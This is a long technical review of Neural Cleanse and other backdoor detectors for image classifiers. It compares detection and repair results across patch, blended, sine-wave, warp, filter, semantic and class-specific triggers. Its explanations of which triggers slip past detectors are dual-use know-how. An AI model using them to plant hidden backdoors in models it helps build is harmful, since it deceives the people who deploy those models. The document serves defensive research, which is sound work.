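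In the paper's experiments, larger samples improved detection when the researchers cut the search short. They shortened it because the full search separated the models too well for sample size to show any effect. They chose 32 images as a good compromise between accuracy and speed.

The choice of size limit caused more trouble. For patch triggers, the AUC was 0.9 on models for handwritten digits and 1.0 on the competition's three other datasets. The digit triggers could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, which is large enough to turn one digit into another. All the wrongly predicted target labels were the digit 8, which is easy to make out of other digits. More images would probably not help, because a patch that paints an 8 over the middle of the picture works on new images too.

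The paper compares several detectors on patch triggers that work on images of every class. The table shows the share of backdoored models each detector caught and, in brackets, the share of clean models it flagged.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | ABS | DF-TND | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% (0%) | 37% (4%) | 0% (2%) | 100% (0%) |
| GTSRB | 100% (0%) | 56% (5%) | 23% (5%) | 100% (0%) |
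| ImageNet, 20 classes | 75% (0%) | 67% (5%) | 76% (5%) | 100% (0%) |
| MNIST | 83% (0%) | 71% (5%) | 5% (4%) | 100% (0%) |

*DeBackdoor* takes most of these figures from an earlier study of the FreeEagle detector, so they do not measure how well Neural Cleanse works with 32 images. Results can also differ greatly between studies. Neural Cleanse detected most of the patch triggers in this comparison with no false alarms, but in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests it missed 44% of the backdoors and flagged 36% of the clean models. DF-TND separated almost all the clean models from the backdoored ones in its developers' tests, but found none of the CIFAR-10 backdoors in this comparison. For a simple patch trigger, a tester who has enough clean images may therefore do better with Neural Cleanse than with some of the methods that need fewer.

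### Images from another source

A tester without images from the right distribution might use similar ones, such as traffic signs from another country, or unrelated photographs. There is little evidence on how well Neural Cleanse would work with either. DF-TND's results with random noise suggest that traces of a trigger can be found without realistic images. These results may not apply to Neural Cleanse, though, because DF-TND looks for strong activations, whereas Neural Cleanse has to change the label of each image.

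Images unlike the model's training data could mislead Neural Cleanse. Suppose a traffic-sign model labels 80% of a tester's holiday photographs "no entry" before any patch is added. A search for "no entry" then has to change only the remaining 20%, so it may return a very small mask and cause a false alarm. If the backdoor targets another label, this extra outlier could also make the real target harder to notice. The tester can check for this by counting how many unpatched images the model assigns to each label. Choosing images so that the predictions are spread evenly would help, though their labels could still be easier or harder to change than those of real signs.

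### Data for repair

Repair has different data requirements from the search because it changes the network, and retraining on a small sample can make the network worse at its normal task. For unlearning, Wang and colleagues used 10% of the original training data, or about 3,500 images for the traffic signs and 37,500 for YouTube Face. For PubFig they used all 5,850 training images. They report that the amount of data generally made little difference, but give no figures for smaller amounts.

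One reason Neural Cleanse gives for repairing a model is that a customer might have validation images but not the original training data. Its unlearning experiments all used training data, so they did not test this situation.

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, tested repair with as little as one image per class. Their method, AWM, leaves the network's weights θ as they are and multiplies each by a mask value between 0 and 1. (These masks apply to weights inside the network, not to pixels.) The method solves

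min over m of: α · ℓ(x) + β · max over Δ of ℓ(x + Δ) + γ · |m|

where ℓ is the network's classification loss with the masked weights. The inner step looks for a single change Δ, of limited size, that causes as many errors as possible when added to the images. The outer step then adjusts the masks so that the network classifies both the original and the changed images correctly. The last term pushes mask values towards zero, which weakens connections that the network can do without.

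AWM starts a new search for Δ in every round. Once the network resists one trigger, the next search has to find another, which reduces the risk of unlearning only one of many valid triggers. The search also does not require the target label, so AWM can repair a model without detecting the backdoor first.

Chai and Chen compared AWM with two other repair methods. ANP removes neurons that react strongly to small disturbances, and IBAU retrains the network against changes that cause errors. The table gives the results for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. Before repair, the network was 87.8% accurate and the trigger worked 97.9% of the time. A success rate of about 10% here means the backdoor is gone, because even a clean model gives the target label to roughly a tenth of the images.

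| Clean images | AWM: accuracy / attack success | ANP: accuracy / attack success | IBAU: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.9% / 10.5% | 85.6% / 10.2% | 86.4% / 11.3% |
| 500 | 83.6% / 12.1% | 83.4% / 11.2% | 84.9% / 35.6% |
| 100 | 83.6% / 11.1% | 81.5% / 11.4% | 78.8% / 97.8% |
| 50 | 80.5% / 11.4% | 81.1% / 11.2% | 73.8% / 98.9% |
| 10 | 76.5% / 9.0% | 60.4% / 32.8% | 60.2% / 97.3% |

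With 5,000 images, all three methods removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. With 100, retraining by IBAU failed to remove the backdoor and lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. Chai and Chen attribute this to retraining on a small sample, which overwrites useful information in the weights. Unlearning in Neural Cleanse also retrains the weights, so it could have the same weakness, but the comparison did not include Neural Cleanse.

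AWM still removed the backdoor with ten images, one per class, plus flipped and cropped copies, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. The loss was much smaller on traffic signs, where one image per class means 43 images. For the same kind of trigger and network, Chai and Chen report that accuracy fell from 98.6% to 96.9% and attack success from 99.0% to 3.7%. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports effective repairs of both convolutional networks and vision transformers with 0.1% of the clean data.

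A tester with very few images could therefore skip detection and repair every model as a precaution. This would avoid relying on unreliable mask norms, but clean models could lose accuracy too, and the tester would not learn whether the supplier had delivered a backdoored model.

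## Why large and image-wide triggers are missed

In the inequality behind Neural Cleanse, δ(target label) ≤ |T|, the norm of the attacker's trigger is an upper limit on the size of the smallest patch that reaches the target label. The limit is 16 for a white square of 4×4 pixels and 256 for one of 16×16 pixels. If the other labels need patches of only 60 or 70, a limit of 256 doesn't guarantee that the target label's patch is smaller than theirs.

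The smallest patch can be much smaller than this limit. A network trained on a large square often reacts to just part of it, in which case the search can still return a small mask. Neural Cleanse can therefore still detect a large trigger, but detection is no longer guaranteed.

### How much of a square the search can keep

In the infected traffic-sign model that Wang and colleagues published with their code, the median norm was about 64 and the cut-off about 38. If other models had the same cut-off and the search were perfect, Neural Cleanse would find every square trigger up to 6×6 pixels, which has a norm of 36. An 8×8 square has a norm of 64, about the same as the median. From that size on, Neural Cleanse can detect the trigger only if part of the square is enough to activate the backdoor.

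| White square | Share of a 32×32 image | Norm | Largest share of the norm that the recovered trigger can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.6% | 16 | All of it |
| 6×6 | 3.5% | 36 | All of it |
| 8×8 | 6.3% | 64 | 59% |
| 10×10 | 9.8% | 100 | 38% |
| 12×12 | 14.1% | 144 | 26% |
| 14×14 | 19.1% | 196 | 19% |
| 16×16 | 25.0% | 256 | 15% |

Reductions of about this size occurred in the recovered triggers for PubFig and Trojan Square, but on traffic signs the search kept 92% of the four-by-four square.

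In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested how large a trigger the detector could catch. They planted white squares from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels in traffic-sign models and left the detector's settings unchanged. The recovered triggers grew along with the originals. Beyond 14×14 pixels, the target label's norm was too similar to the other labels' norms to stand out, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold. If the other labels' norms resembled those in the published example, the trigger recovered for the 14×14 square must have had less than a fifth of the square's norm.

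These results are averages over ten rounds, so single runs may have missed smaller squares or caught larger ones. Larger triggers did not cause more false alarms on uninfected labels.

### Why more labels help

The largest trigger that Neural Cleanse could detect covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits, which have 10 labels, and 39% for YouTube Face, which has 1,283. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of labels. They argue that with more labels, forcing every image to an uninfected label takes a larger patch. This raises the median patch size, so a larger trigger still stands out as unusually small.

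This makes sense because a patch for a clean label must make the model assign that label to images from every other class, and the label must outscore all the others on each image. There are nine other labels when the classes are ten digits, and 1,282 when they are 1,283 people's faces. A few strokes can turn most digits into something like an 8, but a small patch will rarely make every face look like one particular person.

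There is little evidence for the effect, however. The traffic-sign models had more than four times as many labels as the digit models, yet their limit of 19% was almost the same. The two groups of models also differ in image size, colour and network design, any of which could affect the norms. To isolate the effect, someone would have to train models on 10, 50 and 500 labels from the same dataset and plant the same trigger in each.

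### TABOR's tests of size, shape and position

A second group obtained much worse results from Neural Cleanse, even with small triggers. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) varied the size, shape and position of opaque triggers on two datasets. For traffic signs, they used a white square in the top left or bottom right corner and the Firefox logo in the top right or bottom left. They trained a backdoored model for each shape and position at five sizes, from 6×6 to 14×14 pixels, making 20 models. They trained another 20 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, using black squares and Firefox logos from 20×20 to 100×100 pixels. The largest triggers covered about a fifth of the image in both datasets.

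The results table in *TABOR* gives these verdicts for Neural Cleanse:

| Dataset | Backdoors detected | Missed | Wrong label flagged | Verdict on the one clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 5 of 20 | 14 | 1 | False alarm |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 2 of 20 | 18 | 0 | Correct |

Neural Cleanse did no better on small triggers than on large ones, so large triggers don't explain the failures. On traffic signs, it found one of the four triggers at each of the five sizes. It caught a white 6×6 square in the top left corner but missed the same square in the bottom right. On ImageNet, it missed all four triggers of 20×20 pixels, which cover less than 1% of the image, and its only two successes were at 60×60.

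Guo and colleagues also measured how well the recovered triggers matched the originals. Let M be the recovered mask and Mₜ the original one, and let |M · Mₜ| be the sum of their pixel-by-pixel product, which measures the overlap. Then

precision = |M · Mₜ| / |M|

recall = |M · Mₜ| / |Mₜ|

Precision is the share of the recovered trigger that lies on the original, and recall is the share of the original that the search recovered. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

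These figures also reveal the norm of the recovered mask, which the table does not list. Dividing recall by precision gives |M| / |Mₜ|, and the norm of an opaque white square is simply its number of pixels. The 6×6 square in the bottom right corner had a precision of 0.186 and a recall of 0.750, so the recovered norm was 36 × 0.750 / 0.186 = 145. The same calculation for all ten white squares gives:

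| White square | Original norm | Recovered norm, top left | Verdict | Recovered norm, bottom right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 36 | 49 | Detected | 145 | Missed |
| 8×8 | 64 | 79 | Missed | 64 | Missed |
| 10×10 | 100 | 72 | Missed | 79 | Missed |
| 12×12 | 144 | 100 | Missed | 112 | Missed |
| 14×14 | 196 | 98 | Missed | 138 | Missed |

For the 6×6 square in the bottom right corner, the search returned a mask four times as large as the trigger it was looking for. The attacker's square, with a norm of 36, was already a better solution. This miss was therefore a failure of the search and had nothing to do with a large trigger. (If Guo and colleagues rounded the masks to 0 and 1 before measuring them, 145 is the number of pixels and not the norm, but the mask was still far too large.)

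The one white square that Neural Cleanse detected had a recovered norm of 49, well above the cut-off of 38 in the 2019 example. For the test to flag it here, the other labels' norms must have been higher than in that example, or closer together. Higher norms would fit a search that generally stopped before it had shrunk the masks as far as it could.

### Weighing the two sets of results

Wang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to detect white-square triggers of up to 14×14 pixels on traffic signs, while Guo and colleagues found that it missed nine out of ten between 6×6 and 14×14. Both groups used the BadNets recipe and networks with six convolutional layers, and their target label was the same in at least one of the 2019 models. Differences between the triggers are therefore unlikely to explain such a large disagreement.

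Guo and colleagues suggest that changing a trigger's shape, size or position also changes how many other patches can fool the network, and that the search is less likely to find the right patch when there are more of them. That may be part of the answer, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, in which Neural Cleanse found two triggers in deeper networks that it had missed in shallower ones. One was an 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic-sign images, and the other was a 40×40 Firefox logo in the top right corner of ImageNet images. Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors in the deeper networks without false alarms, yet the paper describes these results as consistent with those from the shallower networks.

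Poor settings are another possible explanation. Guo and colleagues tried four starting values for the weight on mask size, from 0.1 down to 0.0000001, and found almost no difference. But they ran this check on a model with the 8×8 square in the bottom right corner, a trigger that Neural Cleanse had missed in the main experiment, so the similar results do not show that any of the four values was suitable. They also did not vary the learning rate or the number of steps in this check.

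Guo and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size, shape and position, so chance may have decided some individual verdicts, but it is unlikely to explain 32 misses in 40 models. Their results are good evidence that Neural Cleanse can fail badly when people other than its developers run it, even with small and simple triggers. This agrees with what Qiu and colleagues found for triggers covering 3.5% of the image. The 2019 limits of 18 to 39% are still better evidence of how detection depends on trigger size, but they come from the developers' own tests on white squares.

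In the ImageNet results for a large trigger, a 100×100 black square in the top left corner, the recovered mask lay entirely inside the square but covered only 3.8% of it, a norm of 380 out of 10,000. Neural Cleanse still missed the backdoor. Either the other labels also had small masks, or their norms were too spread out for this one to be an outlier, or the recovered patch was small because it didn't work well. Precision and recall can't distinguish these cases because they measure only where the mask lies.

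### How TABOR changes the search

Guo and colleagues built their own detector, TABOR, after studying the false triggers that the basic search returned for one clean and one infected traffic-sign model. Some of these triggers were very large or scattered over the image, while others were compact but covered the sign itself. Even when the search found the right trigger, the recovered version often extended beyond the original.

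TABOR uses the same mask M and pattern Δ as Neural Cleanse and adds four penalties to the classification loss:

- R₁ = λ₁ · E(M) + λ₂ · E(Δ′), where E is the sum of the L1 and L2 norms and Δ′ = (1 − M) · Δ is the colour pattern outside the mask. It penalises large triggers.
- R₂ = λ₃ · s(M) + λ₄ · s(Δ′), where s adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalises scattered triggers.
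- R₃ = λ₅ · ℓ(y_true, f(x · (1 − M))). It blanks out the area under the mask and penalises the trigger if the network no longer recognises the image, which suggests that the trigger covered something important.
- R₄ = λ₆ · ℓ(y, f(M · Δ)). It shows the network the trigger by itself, without an image behind it, and penalises the trigger if the network does not give the candidate label y.

TABOR starts the six weights small and adjusts them according to the trigger's success rate, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts λ, until the penalties stop changing.

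The method then applies the median-based outlier test to a new score instead of the mask norm. Let F be 1 wherever the recovered trigger M · Δ is above zero and 0 elsewhere, and let the image measure d by d pixels. The score is

A = log(|F| / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

where a₁ is the share of images that the trigger moves to the candidate label, a₂ is the accuracy on images with the trigger area blanked out, and a₃ is the success rate of the trigger when the network sees nothing else. A low score indicates a likely backdoor. Because of the logarithms, doubling the area of a trigger raises the first term by as much as halving one of the three rates raises the score. A small patch that works badly can therefore score no better than a larger one that works well, whereas the mask norm would favour the small patch.

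TABOR detected the backdoor in all 40 backdoored models and flagged neither of the two clean ones. In most backdoored models it also flagged some uninfected labels, which Guo and colleagues count as a success with errors. By F1 score, its recovered triggers matched the originals better than Neural Cleanse's did in 37 of the 40 models. This count uses one recalculated F1 score, because the published value is inconsistent with its precision and recall. For the 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner, TABOR's F1 score was 0.966, compared with 0.578 for Neural Cleanse.

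Detection does not require a high F1 score, though. TABOR detected a 20×20 Firefox logo on ImageNet with an F1 score of only 0.018, so the recovered trigger barely overlapped the original. Low recall also doesn't necessarily indicate a failure of Neural Cleanse, which is designed to discard parts of the trigger that the backdoor doesn't need.

Guo and colleagues also planted two backdoors in one model. When both led to the same label, TABOR and Neural Cleanse each found one trigger and missed the other. After the researchers unlearned the first trigger and ran the search again, TABOR found the second one on traffic signs but not on ImageNet, and Neural Cleanse found it on neither. On a face model with a Trojan Attack backdoor, both methods identified the right label with no false alarms.

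### Why TABOR does not solve the problem of size

TABOR works well on square triggers covering up to a fifth of the image, but not on triggers that fill it. Its R₁ term penalises large masks, as the norm does in Neural Cleanse. Its R₃ term penalises any opaque trigger that covers the object, because the network cannot recognise a sign once the area under the mask is blank. In a table comparing detection methods, Wang, Zhang and colleagues list both Neural Cleanse and TABOR as dependent on the size of the recovered trigger.

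These penalties follow from the triggers that Guo and colleagues considered, which were geometric shapes and common symbols in the corner of the image. They excluded irregular triggers such as watermarks. They reasoned that a trigger in the middle might hide part of the object and attract attention. This is plausible for an opaque sticker on a stop sign, but a faint pattern can cover the whole sign without hiding it.

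The score is undefined for a pattern that covers every pixel. F is then 1 everywhere, so neighbouring pixels never differ, s(F) is zero, and the second term becomes the logarithm of zero. F would also not count purely black trigger pixels, because their colour value is 0. TABOR nevertheless detected the black squares on ImageNet, perhaps because the recovered colours were not purely black.

*Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, tests a later version of the method on 112 models and five datasets. This version no longer limits triggers to the corners, but it still treats excessive size as the main sign of a false trigger. The paper also reports that most of these oversized false triggers work less often than the triggers that attackers plant. This suggests that large triggers could be judged by their success rate, unless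 the search forces every label to the same rate, as it does in Neural Cleanse.

### Faint patterns over the whole image

Wang and colleagues expected large triggers to be easy for people to see, but left open whether an attacker could make a trigger larger and still inconspicuous. Blended triggers do exactly this. At 10% opacity, each pixel becomes

x′ = 0.9 · x + 0.1 · Δ

No pixel can change by more than 25.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and most change by much less, so the pattern is barely visible. But the mask value is 0.1 at all 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 image, which gives a norm of 102. That is more than six times the norm of the white 4×4 square and well above the median of 64 in the published traffic-sign example. The norm would fall below the cut-off of 38 only if the pattern's opacity were under 3.7%.

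The 10% pattern has a norm of 102, about the same as an opaque 10×10 square. Neural Cleanse could find squares of that size in the 2019 tests, so the norm alone does not make the pattern undetectable.

What matters is whether the search can replace the faint pattern with something more compact. A simplified model shows when this is possible. Suppose that each pixel contributes separately to the target label's score and that fully overwriting pixel i adds an amount gᵢ. A mask then adds

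m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + m₃g₃ + …

If all the gᵢ are equal, overwriting 102 pixels completely has the same effect as tinting all 1,024 at 10%. The norm is 102 either way, so the search cannot reduce it by choosing different pixels. If the most influential pixels contribute three times the average, overwriting 34 of them completely is enough, so the norm falls to 34 and the label counts as infected. The search may also find colours that work better than the attacker's, which would reduce the norm further.

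A real network does not add up pixels in this way. It may have learned to respond to a texture across the whole image, which a few opaque pixels may not resemble. The training images contained the pattern only as a faint tint, so training did not teach the network to react to an opaque fragment. A faint mask also makes the search harder because it weakens the gradients used to update the trigger's colours.

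Modified versions of Neural Cleanse can still detect some image-wide triggers. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, they detected at least 88% of the models with a faint image-wide trigger, far more than their false-alarm rates could explain. Most of those triggers must have had a compact substitute or a sufficiently faint mask.

Measuring size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared mask values, might not make the target label stand out any better. The 10% pattern would then be smaller than the opaque 4×4 square, with a size of √(1,024 × 0.01) = 3.2 compared with 4. But the search would also favour faint changes for the clean labels. Since faint image-wide changes can fool clean networks too, the norms for those labels would probably shrink as well.

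### Sine waves

In a more recent test, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, used a trigger made of stripes that cover the whole image and whose brightness varies like a sine wave. It worked 99.42% of the time in models for handwritten digits and 100% of the time in models for traffic signs. They compared their own detector with Neural Cleanse, MESA and GangSweep, which uses a generative network to produce triggers. Their version of Neural Cleanse included an optimisation from Tao and colleagues' work on better trigger inversion.

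The table shows the share of backdoored labels that each method identified and how often its recovered triggers caused a misclassification.

| Method | MNIST: labels found | MNIST: trigger works | GTSRB: labels found | GTSRB: trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 11% | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| GangSweep | 78% | 6% | 81% | 81% |
| MESA | 50% | 17% | 19% | 74% |
| Isolate Trigger | 99% | 99% | 83% | 82% |

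In the same study, Neural Cleanse did far better with small square triggers, identifying 99% of the backdoored labels on digits and 70% on traffic signs. This comparison is more informative than the absolute figures because the same researchers ran both tests, presumably with the same settings.

Overall accuracy is misleading here because most labels are clean. On the traffic signs with sine waves, Neural Cleanse had an accuracy of 95% but found only 10% of the backdoors. In a model with one infected label out of 43, a detector that never flags anything classifies about 98% of the labels correctly. With ten digits, such a detector would be 90% accurate, and Neural Cleanse reached only 85%. GangSweep found 78% of the backdoors on digits, but its accuracy was 53%, so it was wrong about nearly half of the labels.

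The low success rates of the recovered triggers suggest that a large norm was not the only problem. A trigger that works 8% or 30% of the time falls far short of the search's 99% target, so its norm is not a valid basis for judging the label. Even for the small squares, the recovered triggers worked only 81% and 71% of the time, compared with over 97.5% for all those in the 2019 paper. The search may have been poorly configured for this comparison, or its triggers may have fitted the search images too closely. This implementation failed on sine waves, but a well-tuned version might not.

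### How Isolate Trigger avoids comparing sizes

Sun, Zhang and colleagues' detector uses the labels a model gives to altered images, not the size of the trigger. Its first stage, Steps, trains a generator to find a change to a clean image that strengthens the image's correct label. It then reverses the sign of that change, which pushes the image away from its own class without aiming at any other. A backdoored model should assign these altered images to the attacker's target label unusually often. For each original class, the method sorts the other labels into two groups by how many images reached them and treats the group with the higher counts as suspicious.

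This stage is fast because it does not search for each label separately. It took 0.27 seconds per traffic-sign image, compared with 74.84 seconds for Neural Cleanse, and the advantage grows with the number of labels.

The second stage narrows down where the trigger lies. It makes small changes to an image and records how far the output of the suspect model moves, then subtracts the movement of a clean model's output for the same changes:

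E = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(xᵢ)‖

Here xᵢ is the changed image, f is the suspect model and f_s is the clean one. The method keeps only places where E is moderate, because Sun, Zhang and colleagues expect the highest values to come from ordinary features of the object and the lowest from noise. It then searches for the trigger again, concentrating on the remaining places. This stage took 541 seconds per image on high-resolution faces, about twice as long as Neural Cleanse.

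The clean model is hard to obtain because the tester has to train it on local clean data, and a customer with enough data to train a good classifier might not have needed to download one. A rough model may be enough for the subtraction, but one trained on very few images could react to different features from the suspect model and leave misleading differences.

The recovered stripes were also not very close to the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average difference per pixel was 0.23 for digits and 0.29 for traffic signs, compared with 0.005 and 0.022 for the small squares. Unlearning the stripes still reduced the sine wave's success rate to 2.17% and 2.60%. Some of this reduction may not have depended on an accurate trigger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note that, once the target label is known, unlearning even with randomly generated images as triggers can reduce an attack's success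 rate to below 30%.

When the researchers ran the method on clean models, it found changes that moved 81% of digit images, 74% of traffic signs and 90% of faces to a single label. They call these changes natural backdoors and recommend repairing them. For a tester who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, natural backdoors are potential false alarms. A high success rate alone does not show whether a trigger comes from an attacker or from a network's ordinary weaknesses, so a detector that accepts triggers of any size needs another way to distinguish them.

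## Why feature-space and semantic triggers are missed

Neural Cleanse searches for one mask and one pattern to apply to all the images, so even without a penalty on mask size, it could not reproduce a trigger that changes each image differently. This rules out even simple changes, such as turning a photograph into its negative. Natural objects used as triggers, and triggers that work on only some classes, cause other difficulties.

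### What a mask and a pattern can express

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula for a changed pixel is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Since m and Δ are the same for every image, the search can only multiply a pixel by a number from 0 to 1 and add a constant. If two images have the values x and z at the same pixel, then

x′ − z′ = (1 − m) · (x − z)

Applying the same mask and pattern to two images can therefore shrink or preserve the difference between them at a pixel, but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign.

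Inversion, which turns x into 1 − x, reverses the sign of the difference between two images at a pixel, because the lighter value becomes the darker. A contrast stretch such as 1.5x − 0.25 multiplies the difference by 1.5, except where values reach black or white. A one-pixel shift gives each pixel its neighbour's old value, so two images that agreed at a pixel can differ there afterwards.

For each change, the table gives the closest version that a mask and a pattern can produce, measured by average squared error. The results are based on an assumed average pixel value of 0.5 and an assumed correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring pixels.

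| Change | Exact new value | Closest possible version | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 1 − x | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contrast stretch | 1.5x − 0.25 | x | 0 |
| Shift by one pixel | The neighbour's value | 0.95x + 0.025 | 0.05 |

The closest Neural Cleanse can get to a negative is a plain grey rectangle that hides the whole picture. For the contrast stretch, the closest it can get is the original image, and for the shift, it is a slightly faded image in which nothing has moved. None of these is likely to activate a backdoor that an attacker trained with the real change.

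The search still returns a trigger, as it does for any label. In an example from *BEAGLE*, Neural Cleanse searched an ImageNet model whose actual trigger was a slight warp. The trigger it recovered was as large as the natural features that would move images to the same label, much as pasting a cat onto a photograph would probably change its label to "cat". The mask norm therefore did not indicate a backdoor.

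### Filters, warps and styles

Some colour filters fit the formula. For instance, a black pattern with a mask value of 0.2 everywhere darkens a picture by 20%. The only problem is the mask's size, since its norm on a 32×32 image is 205, about three times the median in the published traffic-sign example.

Most photo filters do more than this. Neural Cleanse uses one mask value for all three colour channels, so it cannot halve the contrast in red and leave blue unchanged. In a sepia filter, the new red value also depends on the old green and blue values, which the formula does not allow. The TrojAI programme used Instagram-style filters, including sepia, as triggers. Reese and colleagues point out that these filters challenge many detectors' assumption that a trigger occupies a compact area.

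A warp such as WaNet shifts parts of the image by small distances, so each pixel takes its colour from a nearby point. Pixel colours change little inside an evenly coloured area and much more at an edge. The largest changes follow the outlines of objects, which vary between photographs, so no fixed mask can match them all.

A style-change trigger gives a photograph the texture of another picture, such as one of elephant skin, but keeps its content recognisable. The new colour of a pixel can depend on a large part of the original image. Wang, Mei and colleagues, who developed the detector FeatureRE, argue that earlier searches fail on such triggers because they assume a fixed pattern.

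Other attackers use a neural network to generate a different faint pattern δ(x) for each image x. Even if a search could add any fixed amount to each pixel, the best fixed pattern by squared error would be the average of δ(x) over all the images. That average is zero at any pixel that the trigger lightens in half of the images and darkens by the same amount in the other half.

### Natural objects and scenes

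A semantic trigger can fit the mask and pattern exactly. For example, if an attacker digitally pastes the same sunglasses onto the same part of every photograph, the sunglasses are a patch trigger. But real sunglasses turn with the head, look larger or smaller depending on distance, and reflect different light, so one mask and one pattern can't reproduce all these versions.

The search may not need to reproduce every version of a trigger. If the network responds to sunglasses anywhere in the picture, one version that works on nearly all the clean images is enough. But if it responds only to sunglasses over the eyes, a pair pasted at a fixed position will miss the eyes in many photographs unless the faces are aligned. A property of the scene, such as evening light or a wet road, may be impossible to paste in.

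Natural triggers can also be too weak for the 99% success target. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to mislabel photographs that happened to contain a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. These triggers worked on only 31 to 43% of such photographs. A patch that imitated one of these objects and worked no more often would miss the target, so the search would have to find a stronger, and probably larger, patch.

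*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday objects as triggers for three face-recognition networks. Neural Cleanse was one of four defences that did not perform as expected. The paper's main explanation is that the defences rely on poisoned and clean inputs producing different behaviour inside the model. This explanation fits defences that compare activations better than it fits Neural Cleanse, which detects backdoors from the model's outputs and the mask norms.

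Even if a search found the trigger object, the tester could not easily tell whether an attacker planted its link to a label or the network learned that link from ordinary photographs. Casper and colleagues compare the link they planted between forks and the label "cicada" to the link between forks and food that any network trained on ImageNet learns.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

A source-specific trigger works only on images from classes the attacker chose. For example, a white square might turn stop signs into "speed limit" but have no effect on other signs. A mask and pattern can represent this square exactly, but the search misses it because it assumes that a trigger works on every class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) attributes this assumption to trigger-reconstruction methods in general.

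If a traffic-sign model has 43 equally common classes, a trigger that works only on stop signs affects one of the 42 classes other than the target, or 2.4% of their images. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that works on 99% of them, so the patch it must find can be larger than the attacker's trigger.

A network could generalise such a trigger to other classes, which would make the trigger easier to find. The TrojAI team discouraged this by also putting triggers on some correctly labelled images from other classes. In other models, the trigger worked only in a particular colour or on a particular part of the object. The search can find the right colour, but if the trigger must be on the lower left of a sign, a fixed mask will miss that spot when the sign's position in the picture changes.

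The remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed, a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, uses only images from the source class. For N labels it takes N × (N − 1) searches:

| Model | Labels | Ordinary searches | Pairwise searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |

Wang and colleagues measured 14.6 seconds per search for YouTube Face. At that speed, the pairwise version would take about 278 days instead of 5.2 hours. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of N to a factor of log N, or about 54 hours with base-2 logarithms. They did not work out the algorithm, and it is not obvious how it would work. A search over a group of 20 source classes must still find a patch that flips all 20, so a shortcut from one of them would barely shrink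 the patch.

The pairwise search worked on the one pair of digits that Wang and colleagues tried, but with more labels, each search has less data and there are more chances of a false alarm. Half of the PubFig test set provides 325 images for an ordinary search but only five for a search limited to one source class. For some pairs, such as two similar speed-limit signs, a small patch is also enough to make a model without a backdoor mistake one for the other.

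Searches over pairs take even longer in object detection, where a network finds and labels several objects in each picture. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed an average of 50 hours per model in one TrojAI round, where the limit was ten minutes.

### Why a small patch may still reveal the backdoor

Neural Cleanse might still catch a given backdoor despite these limits, because the patch it finds does not have to resemble the attacker's trigger. In the two Trojan Attack models, for instance, a much smaller patch in another part of the image led to the same label. A network trained on warped pictures might likewise respond to a few pixels that look like a bent line.

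For warps, the outcome is hard to predict from the formula. *WaNet* (2021), which introduced the warping attack, reports that its backdoored models had an anomaly index below 2 on every dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the index was even lower than for the clean models. The paper attributes this to warping working differently from pasting a patch.

Like Neural Cleanse, Tao and colleagues' later search applies one fixed change to every image, but it gave WaNet models anomaly indices above 2. Unless those were false alarms, a suitable small patch existed and Neural Cleanse failed to find it. In that case, a better optimiser would have been enough to find the patch, without a new kind of search.

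### Measurements with patches, filters and warps

*BEAGLE* tested Neural Cleanse on five kinds of trigger, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. It also tested two versions of ABS, which looks for suspicious neurons before reconstructing a trigger. One version searches for a patch and the other for a linear change of colour. The table shows the share of models each detector classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

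| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS, patch search | ABS, colour search | BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, all source classes | 88% | 93% | 80% | 98% |
| Polygon, one source class | 53% | 83% | 58% | 90% |
| Nashville filter | 55% | 68% | 90% | 93% |
| Toaster filter | 45% | 58% | 60% | 88% |
| WaNet warp | 65% | 65% | 55% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse did well only on polygon triggers that worked on all source classes. In the paper's example, the polygon it recovered closely resembled the original. Larger tests in TrojAI rounds 2 and 3 support this result. Neural Cleanse detected 170 of 181 such backdoors there, though it also flagged 171 of 1,056 clean models.

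Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on source-specific polygons and both filters. On warps, it classified 26 of 40 models correctly, and random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time. It may therefore have detected some sign of the warping backdoors, but its accuracy was far too low for a reliable test.

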